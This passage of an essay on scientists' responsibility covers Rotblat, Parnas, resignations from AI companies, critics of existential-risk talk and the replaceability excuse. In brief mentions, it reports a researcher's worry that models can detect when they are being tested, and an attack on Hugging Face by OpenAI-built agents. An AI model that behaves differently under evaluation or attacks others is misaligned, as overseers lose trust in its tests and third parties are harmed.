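The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a Soviet spy. Rotblat easily refuted it because the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

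The project succeeded without him. Its scientists tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Because he kept silent, his departure also could not prompt colleagues to ask whether their own reasons still held.

In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, although many others had joined for the same reason he had. Rotblat later collected their reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about their work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

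This raises doubts about Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it judged AI impossible to build safely. At Los Alamos, the condition for stopping was simpler and the facts were clearer, yet according to Holdren only one scientist acted on them.

Rotblat spoke out once he was free to. He moved into medical physics, where he could be confident his research would do good, and helped organise the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about the good and evil uses of nuclear energy. His work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss how to reduce nuclear danger. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. His departure had achieved almost nothing by itself, and his influence came from the decades he then spent speaking out.

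### Parnas: leaving in order to speak

In 1985 the Pentagon put David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, on a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The panel's ten members earned $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. Parnas resigned on 28 June, within about two months of joining, and submitted his letter with eight short essays explaining why.

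He was no opponent of military research, and had worked for years on software for fighter aircraft. His objection, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), was that nobody could ever have good reason to trust this system. He argued roughly as follows:

1. The software would have to identify and track targets, and tell them from decoys, without its programmers knowing beforehand what either would look like.
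2. Engineers could not test it under realistic conditions before a real attack.
3. Large programs always contain errors, and programmers find many of them only in use.
4. An attack would be over too quickly for anyone to correct the program.

Parnas refused for a different reason from Wiener, who feared that missiles would work. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he said that the public was being misled and that he did not want to take part in the fraud. He also thought the project was dangerous because it would provoke rival weapons.

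Other experts could check Parnas's essays, and they disagreed with him. The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, judged the software achievable in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986). Parnas took his case to a committee of Congress in December 1985, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Science for the People (1986) reported that scientists in universities and industry also organised a boycott of the programme's research money.

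The programme continued for years without Parnas, but the United States never built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. This fits Parnas's prediction but does not show that he stopped the system from being built, because the lasers and sensors were also far from ready, the cost was enormous and the cold war ended.

Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out and was surprised that he did not. His description of those who stayed resembles Rotblat's. Scientists who knew the system Reagan had described was not real told Parnas, without embarrassment, "but it is good for my laboratory".

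### Coxon and other departures from AI companies

Several researchers have resigned from AI companies over safety since 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and would let former staff keep their shares. Kokotajlo then helped organise an open letter, endorsed by Hinton and Bengio, that asked AI companies to let employees raise concerns in public.

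Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI broke up the team. Within two weeks, Leike joined Anthropic to continue the work, so his refusal applied only to OpenAI.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry. The letter did not accuse Anthropic of any particular failing, so the company had little to answer and carried on as before.

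Jacob Coxon went further than Leike and left the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

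Coxon insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt", and he had some evidence. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years "at the lab", which treats his two employers as one. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" and because models can now detect when people are testing them. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake.

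So his charge that neither company was acting responsibly is a judgement about the race, not a report of secret misconduct. That makes it less damaging than a leaked document would be, but harder to dismiss, because Amodei describes the same pressure. A reporter complained in Fortune (2026) that posts like this leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The complaint is fair, and Parnas's essays are an example of a more useful way to resign.

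More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight. Others had given much the same warning before, as Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. One difference was that colleagues who had not resigned publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade, as Newport recounts in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

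In Hirschman's terms, Hubinger and Clark used voice without exit, meaning they spoke out but did not leave. They kept their access and influence, but Hirschman described how insiders' objections can lose their effect. Officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the American government were allowed to dissent, and their colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them.

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down, which Elon Musk backed. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen". Anthropic had already made a similar call in June, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Coxon therefore probably affected the timing of Amodei's call and the size of its audience more than its content.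 Both companies went on building more capable models.

### Does refusal leave the work to the less scrupulous?

Wiener saw the main objection to his position. A year after his letter, he wrote in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying to would only leave their development to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He recommended that scientists help the public understand the work and keep their own research to fields far from war, such as physiology.

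The replaceability argument is that someone else would have done the same work anyway. The objection here adds that the replacement will do the work worse. Parnas accepted this objection in some cases, and agreed with Einstein that refusing to work on weapons may sometimes "put the world in the hands of its worst enemies". He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he did not rule out more precise weapons that could spare civilians.

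The strength of the objection depends on the job. Leike's departure may have made OpenAI's models more dangerous if his successor cared less about safety. Coxon's work helped make models more capable, and a less scrupulous person in the same post would probably have trained much the same model. The case for staying is therefore weakest for people whose work contributes most directly to the race.

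The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that people are responsible for what they do themselves, and not only for how the world turns out. In his example, George, a chemist who needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that a theory which simply tells George to take the job misses something, because it treats his deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation. If George helps make the weapon, he is complicit in its use in a way that someone who refused is not.

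This explains why refusing can be right even when it changes nothing. It does not show that refusing is always right, since George's refusal does not help the victims of a more zealous chemist. If he could reliably sabotage or slow the research, he would have a good reason to take the job.

People are poor judges of whether they are restraining an organisation or just working for it. Hirschman noticed that the worse an organisation becomes, the more its loyal members feel they must stay to prevent something even worse. Because this reason for staying grows stronger as things deteriorate, it can't help them decide when to leave. An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave and telling someone who will hold them to it.

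The objection also depends on replacements being easy to find, and they are harder to find when many people refuse together, as in the "Star Wars" boycott. A single resignation does a large laboratory little harm, but the laboratory could not easily replace half of its senior researchers. Coxon's call to his colleagues makes more sense as an attempt to start a collective refusal than as a way to withhold his own labour.

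Rotblat doubted that individual conscience was enough. Forty years after leaving Los Alamos, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because moral ideas "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts". He concluded that people should concentrate on preventing such a situation.

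## Critics who look to companies rather than individual conscience

Some critics go further than Rotblat and think the public pays too much attention to scientists' consciences. They argue that stories about famous researchers' feelings make it harder to see which companies control AI and whom it already harms.

The best-known statement of this view was a reply to the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause and which Bengio signed. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about powerful digital minds overshadowed those recommendations.

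They listed harms that were already happening. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that profit a few firms, synthetic media was spreading rapidly, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," and they wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

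The pause letter said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Gebru and her co-authors agreed, but added that academics enjoying an "AI summer" should not make them either, since most depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted decisions to include the people AI affects most, such as immigrants who face automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output, and artists whose work companies had taken.

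The critics make three claims that need separate tests. They argue that insiders who repent gain an authority earlier critics never had, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm, and that language about "humanity" leaves nobody accountable.

### Repentant insiders and earlier critics

Maria Farrell, a writer who has long worked with digital-rights groups, made the argument about repentance in "The Prodigal Techbro", an essay for The Conversationalist (2020). In the biblical parable, a son wastes his inheritance, ends up starving in a pigsty and goes home to beg for work as a servant, but his father throws him a party. Farrell's "tech bro" is an executive who discovers that his former employer does harm and moves straight on to book deals and TED talks. Unlike the son, he doesn't accept a loss of status. He also doesn't say that he got things wrong and that people were hurt, which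 Farrell considers the most important part.

One of Farrell's examples is Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who later ran the Center for Humane Technology. Another is Ross Lajeunesse, who joined Google in 2008, lobbied for it in Asia and left in 2019, writing that the company had changed. She answers that Google had been avoiding tax and invading privacy for years before he arrived, and had only begun to treat some insiders the way it already treated outsiders.

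She thinks this creates a moral hazard, because people have little reason to refuse the money at the start if they can take it and still become moral authorities later. She thinks it also limits the proposed remedies, because former insiders tend to want to restore the founders' good intentions while leaving the companies' power intact. In a later post, *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020), she complained that a Netflix documentary on social media had made the same mistake, crowding out people who had "wrecked their careers" by speaking early.

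Google forced Timnit Gebru out in December 2020 after a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper, although the company said she had resigned. Two months later it fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell. Hinton was a vice president at Google at the time. When he resigned in 2023, he praised the company, and his departure made headlines around the world. CNN asked him afterward about critics like Gebru and Mitchell, and he said their concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over.

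But this does not show that Hinton owes his authority to repentance. He already had a Turing Award, and he denies any guilt. Bengio fits Farrell's description a little better because he admits a fault and now runs a well-funded organisation to put things right. He never left a technology company to do so, though, and he names the warning he ignored. Neither man discusses anyone his work has already hurt.

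Status also affects whose concerns are heard in less dramatic ways. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists and activists and found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on automation and numbers, while complaints based on personal experience had more difficulty gaining it. This gives a celebrated computer scientist who estimates the probability of extinction an advantage over a content moderator who has nightmares, whether or not the scientist regrets his work.

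The opposite risk to Farrell's moral hazard is that if nobody welcomed people who leave late, fewer would leave, and the public would lose witnesses such as Kokotajlo. Farrell accepts that everyone needs second chances. She asks converts to read the existing research, "sit quietly at the back and listen", and pass their invitations on to people who did the work earlier. This is also sensible advice for whoever sends the invitations. A parliamentary committee has good reason to ask Hinton how neural networks learn, but much less reason to prefer him to Gebru on what companies should have to disclose.

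### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, made the charge of distraction in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." A few months later an editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

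The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harm is true only if the warnings cause people or institutions to do less about that harm than they otherwise would. The warnings and the neglect could happen together without one causing the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point about the common argument that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from everything else. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the investment made people more worried about extinction.

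The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

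The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

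The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen compared with the group that read nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in first test | Change in third experiment |
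|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative, a fall of 0.42. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, which was not an exact repeat because it had no British participants. The rise of 0.18 was the only change in the table that remained significant after the correction. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

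This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, treating the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

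Her caution is right, because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, while newspapers, legislatures and foundations have to choose among them with limited front-page space, hearing time and money. Some of the experiments also asked for rankings, which are closer to a real choice, but participants still didn't have to give anything up. Because the researchers chose the headlines, the results also don't show which stories editors would otherwise have run. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention remain an open question.

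Warnings of extinction reached the White House and Downing Street in 2023, and the British government held an international summit on AI safety that November. This shows that officials took up the subject, but not that they gave other issues less attention as a result. To find that out, somebody would have to count hearings, grants and articles about, say, discrimination by algorithms, and estimate how many there would have been without the warnings. There might have been fewer, since alarm about AI can also draw attention to the subject as a whole.

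### Who is "we"?

The critics have a stronger case about language. The pause letter, as reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), includes the questions "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" This "we" covers both chief executives and people who label data for a living, but only the chief executives have any say in these decisions. Similarly, when Hinton remarked in November 2026 that "we" might have been better off never developing AI, he included billions of people who had no part in developing it.

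Still, the pause letter later calls on "all AI labs" to stop training, so it does name who must act. The criticism applies more to the 22-word statement that followed in May, which names nobody.

Gebru and her co-authors also objected to the letter's assumption that society must adapt to disruptions "that AI will cause", replying that the race to build larger systems is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the ways nobody ends up answerable for AI into nine categories. One of these ways is describing AI as inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond human control. Amodei's argument for building AI starts with such a claim, that somebody will build it anyway. The claim may be correct, but each company that acts on it has still made a choice.

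Companies also divide up the work in ways that leave nobody feeling responsible, so better wording would not be enough. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they often thought that dealing with the harm was somebody else's job.

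Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody needs to understand the whole. It is efficient, but it also lets people treat whoever uses their part as outside their concern:

- A participant who made general-purpose tools compared himself to somebody who sells pipe-making machinery to a customer who then makes gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."
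- An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation thought that biased output was a matter for the client who finally deployed the service.
- A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

The machinery argument is the same one Ng makes with his example of the electric motor. Widder and Nafus did not find the participants evasive. The translation engineer, for example, apologised at the start because he thought his simple project had nothing to do with ethics.

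The interviews also show how little individuals can do by following their conscience in such an arrangement. One engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that her software would report them for taking breaks. She and her team could only stall, giving the project a low priority until the client went away. At another company, executives cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns, and an engineer who agreed with the decision learned of it from an announcement.

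The 27 interviewees, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, cannot represent the whole industry. Most worked outside the few giant companies that build and sell their own systems from start to finish, where it should be easier to say who is in charge. But later research describes the same pattern. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the interviews to explain how responsibility spreads until each firm looks after only its own component, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

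Widder and Nafus suggest three remedies. Companies could state who does which ethical task. They could strengthen the links between suppliers and customers, for instance with contracts that require a supplier to disclose where its data came from. Or they could give up modularity for some purposes and build software with the people it will affect. The last is the most thorough and by far the slowest. One team met community health workers regularly for about two years to produce a patient intake form. Contracts look more practical for large AI companies, though they protect only the interests that one of the parties chooses to include.

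### Iris Marion Young's alternative

In *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, a summary of the interviews, Widder (2023) compares OpenAI with Nike. OpenAI denied responsibility for the low pay of workers who filtered traumatic material for ChatGPT, because a subcontractor employed them. Nike had once said much the same about the factories that made its shoes.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory of responsibility for cases like Nike's. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) explains that a clothing retailer may buy from thousands of suppliers, each under pressure from the firm above it. The factory owner says that competitors would undercut higher wages, and the government says that investors would go elsewhere. Each excuse is partly true. Young calls the result structural injustice, in which people and institutions pursue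 their own aims, mostly within accepted rules, and together leave a large group open to domination or deprivation.

The usual way to assign responsibility, which Young calls the liability model, looks for a particular person whose voluntary act caused the harm. Young keeps this model for thugs who beat workers and managers who break the law. For the structure itself she adds a *social connection model*, with five features:

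1. It does not isolate culprits, so finding one person guilty does not clear everybody else.
2. It questions the background conditions that people treat as normal.
3. It looks forward more than back, because the harm is still going on.
4. Everyone whose actions contribute to the structure shares the responsibility.
5. They can discharge it only by acting together.

On Young's model, responsibility comes from taking part, and nobody has to trace a particular harm to a particular paper. Hinton's defence that the field would have lost only "a week or two" without him therefore hardly matters.

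Sharing a responsibility does not mean having an equal amount of it. In a lecture reported by the Carnegie Council, Young gave four considerations for deciding where to put one's effort: power over the structure, privilege within it, interest in changing it, and the ability to act collectively. Applied to AI, they might look like this:

| | Senior researcher | Chief executive | User |
|---|---|---|---|
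| Power | Hard to replace, so managers listen | Chooses suppliers, budgets and release dates | Almost none alone |
| Privilege | High pay and prestige | Wealth and political access | Cheap help with everyday tasks |
| Interest in change | Wants work that does no harm | Wants rules that also bind rivals | Wants safe products and a secure job |
| Collective ability | Colleagues and professional bodies | Industry agreements | Unions, consumer groups and elections |

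The chief executive has the most to do and can begin at once by writing decent pay and psychological care into contracts with the firms that supply data workers. A senior researcher can ask where a model will be used and refuse to hand the ethics paperwork to a contractor, but will achieve more by organising colleagues. A user who quietly cancels a subscription can change little alone, like Young's single shopper who refuses to buy a factory's shirts, and would do more by joining a union that bargains over AI.

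Young argues that victims also share responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in change and know most about what is wrong. Data workers, for example, could organise, although they may need support from better-protected people if their employers punish them for it.

"Everyone shares responsibility" may be as vague as "humanity should act". The four considerations make it less vague by giving the executive a much larger share than the user, but they set no standard for how much action is enough, and nobody enforces them. A company could also welcome a theory that replaces blame with forward-looking duties. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's last book, that people who keep neglecting such a duty must at some point become blameworthy for it. Her point improves the model. A laboratory head who accepted a duty to reduce the risks in 2023 could fairly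 face blame in 2026 for having done too little, even if nobody could blame him for the state of AI when he accepted it.

### The pioneers' reply

Hinton and Bengio can answer that they also talk about present harms. In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, Hinton began with AI that feeds people content to make them indignant, governments that use it for mass surveillance and criminals who use it for phishing. He then turned to machines more intelligent than people and warned that companies seeking short-term profit would not put safety first. Bengio worked on discrimination for years before he worried about extinction, and the declaration he signed with The Elders in 2026 is mostly about harms that have already begun.

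This answers the charge that they ignore such harms, but listing a harm doesn't mean giving it equal effort. LawZero exists to prevent loss of control of AI, and Hinton often raises that risk in interviews. The two men would say that loss of control carries the highest stakes. They could add that people who might die in a future catastrophe have no more say in a laboratory's decisions than today's data workers do.

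The critics' dismissal of "imaginary" digital minds has also held up poorly, because the attack on Hugging Face made one hypothetical danger a real harm with an identifiable victim. But the attack supports the other half of the 2023 reply, since people at OpenAI had built the agents and decided how to contain them.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna still treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two versions of the same hype, but Mitchell has moved closer to Bengio. In February 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because the risks to people grow as they give agents more control. She based that conclusion on harms to privacy, security and safety, not on a forecast of extinction.

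## Two excuses: someone else would have done it, and no one could have known

When Hinton left Google, he told The New York Times (2023) that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He did not sound fully convinced, since he called it an excuse. By December 2025 he was making the point in earnest. He said that without him AI might have arrived a week or two later, and that he had not been very aware of the risks. On Iris Marion Young's account of shared responsibility, neither point changes what he should do now. But both could affect how much he is to blame, and many other AI pioneers could make the same two points about themselves.

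### The replaceability argument

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. If I had not done the work, someone else would have done it, about as soon and in much the same way.
2. So the harm would have happened without me.
3. People are to blame for a harm only if it would not have happened without them.
4. So I am not to blame.

Step 1 is a historical claim, while step 3 is a moral one that philosophers have tested on imaginary cases since the 1970s.

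One such case is Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who can take a weapons job or leave it to a keener rival. Williams gave George strong reasons to accept. George is in poor health, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. The older chemist who tells him about the job isn't keen on chemical warfare either. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), the view that George should take the job rests on "negative responsibility", the doctrine that people are responsible for what they fail to prevent as well as for what they do. Williams thought this made George responsible for too much, including the rival's zeal.

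Williams thought that what would happen otherwise can matter. In a companion case, Jim can shoot one captive or watch a soldier shoot all twenty, and Williams supposed that Jim should probably shoot. Jim and George can both say that taking part would reduce the harm. Hinton's defence is weaker because he says only that his taking part made little difference. That removes one reason against doing the work but gives no reason to do it.

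Jonathan Glover discussed a closer parallel in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). A scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says, correctly, that someone equally good would otherwise have taken it. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences, so he accepted that there is little to object to when this excuse is true. But he thought people use it too readily, because one person's choice also influences what others are willing to do.

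He also gave an example of harm done in tiny portions. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly robbed somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the whole village still goes hungry, but every bandit can say that he made no difference to anyone, because no villager can notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that each bandit must answer for a fraction of the total harm, however small.

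The same reasoning applies to Hinton's "week or two". If 2,000 researchers each brought AI forward by one week, and the weeks added up, together they brought it forward by 38 years, even though each could truthfully call their own contribution small.

Derek Parfit went further in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on five mistakes in "moral mathematics". In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither would be to blame for the murder. Parfit refuted step 3 by arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

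Another of Parfit's cases gives the replaceability argument some support. Four people on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. You should save the ten, even though joining the platform would let you claim a quarter of the credit for saving a hundred. So a researcher who is choosing what to work on should ask who would replace her. But it is a mistake to use the answer afterwards to clear every member of a group that did harm together.

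Parfit's reply has a gap, because both of his gunmen fired. A rival who would have invented a method but never did has done nothing and belongs to no harmful group. The comparison might therefore not apply to an inventor whose replacement was only hypothetical. But it does apply to Hinton because, as he points out himself, many people developed AI together, and all of them acted, as the gunmen did.

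### A discovery made six months early

An example with invented numbers helps to separate causal responsibility from blame. Ana, a computer scientist, publishes a training method in January. A rival laboratory would have published the same method in July. It has two effects:

- Hospitals start using it at once to diagnose an illness, which saves 500 patients a month.
- Years later, companies use it to build very powerful AI, which might cause a disaster that kills a million people. On Ana's timetable the chance of this is 10 per cent. Each extra month that safety researchers have to prepare would lower it by 0.1 percentage points.

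| | Ana publishes in January | Rival publishes in July |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 10% | 9.4% |
| Expected deaths in the disaster | 100,000 | 94,000 |
| Patients saved from January to June | 3,000 | 0 |

Ana's work is among the causes of the whole risk, or 100,000 expected deaths, but the difference she made is much smaller. Without her, the expected toll would have been 6,000 lower, while 3,000 patients would have died waiting for July. Her discovery therefore caused a net 3,000 expected deaths. If she had been only two weeks ahead of her rivals, the net figure would have been 250. That is a small fraction of the total, but it is still many deaths, so even a lead of a week or two can matter when the risk is this large.

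The calculation depends heavily on whether safety researchers can use the extra time. Amodei doubts they could have in 2023, because he thinks the models were too weak to teach anyone much about losing control of AI. If researchers can't begin to prepare until the method exists, a six-month delay only moves everything back by six months. The chance of disaster stays at 10 per cent, and Ana's early discovery is a gain of 3,000 patients. Anyone estimating how much harm a pioneer did by speeding up the field first has to establish whether researchers could have used the extra time.

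Ana's blame depends on what she knew or should have known, so none of these figures measures it. If she had good reason to think the method harmless, she is not to blame for any of the deaths. If she knew every number in the table, she chose an expected loss of 3,000 lives and would need a very good reason for it. If she knew about the disaster but not about the rival, she went ahead believing that she alone was causing 100,000 expected deaths. The rival's existence makes the result of her choice less bad, but it does not excuse the choice, because she did not know about him.

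### How replaceable were the advances?

The general evidence favours step 1. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus. In the conversation that Sun reported, Hinton said that without Newton or Einstein "things would have been delayed a lot". He may overestimate the delay in Newton's case, at least for calculus.

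Such a list shows that many discoveries had a second discoverer, but not that all did. It is also a poor guide to how much longer the second discoverer would have taken, because rivals usually stop working on a problem once another scientist publishes the solution.

Several people worked out versions of backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. It works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each number inside the network contributed, so that training can adjust those numbers. Seppo Linnainmaa described the core calculation in 1970, in a Finnish thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos proposed a version in his doctoral thesis at Harvard in 1974, and David Parker and LeCun each worked out versions in the mid-1980s. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account in Nature in 1986. Hinton has never claimed to have invented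 the method, and credits Rumelhart with rediscovering it.

So no single inventor was indispensable. But twelve years passed between Werbos's thesis and the Nature paper, and few people used the method in that time. The rarer contribution was to show what backpropagation could do and to keep working on neural networks when others had given up. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton recalls that almost everybody in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, and that journals in the field basically refused to publish work on them. He kept going partly because he is "very good at ignoring what other people say". Few people are ready to step in when a field is unpopular, so his account is hard to reconcile with a delay of only a week or two.

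His estimate is more plausible for 2012, when he and his students Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky built a network that recognised objects in photographs. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) attributes the sudden success of deep learning from 2010 to large collections of data and cheap video-game processors, not to any profound theoretical breakthrough. Anybody could buy the processors, and in 2011 Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had won a traffic-sign recognition contest with a similar kind of network. Someone else would probably have achieved much the same result within a year or so.

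Over his whole career, then, Hinton may well have brought AI forward by months or even a few years, though nobody can check this. He is at least consistent, because he shares credit as readily as blame. In the 1980s he and Terry Sejnowski developed an early neural network called the Boltzmann machine. They agreed that if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for it, they would split the money. When Hinton won in 2024, Sejnowski refused his share, and they used it to set up a prize for young researchers that bears Sejnowski's name.

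### The scientists who stopped together

The excuse that someone else would have done it works only for individuals. If Hinton had stopped in 1986, LeCun could have continued, but if everyone had stopped, nobody would have been left to replace them. Whether a whole field can stop is a separate question, and biologists once showed that it can temporarily.

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another. Some of them feared that this recombinant DNA might produce bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the dangers. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although many disliked it. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of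 them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with safety measures matched to the risk of each experiment, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines the following year.

A biologist who wanted to ignore the moratorium could have said that someone else would soon do the experiment anyway. That would have been false, because the other biologists had stopped. So whether step 1 is true depends partly on what scientists are willing to do together. If every researcher in a field continues because the others will, each helps make the others' excuse true.

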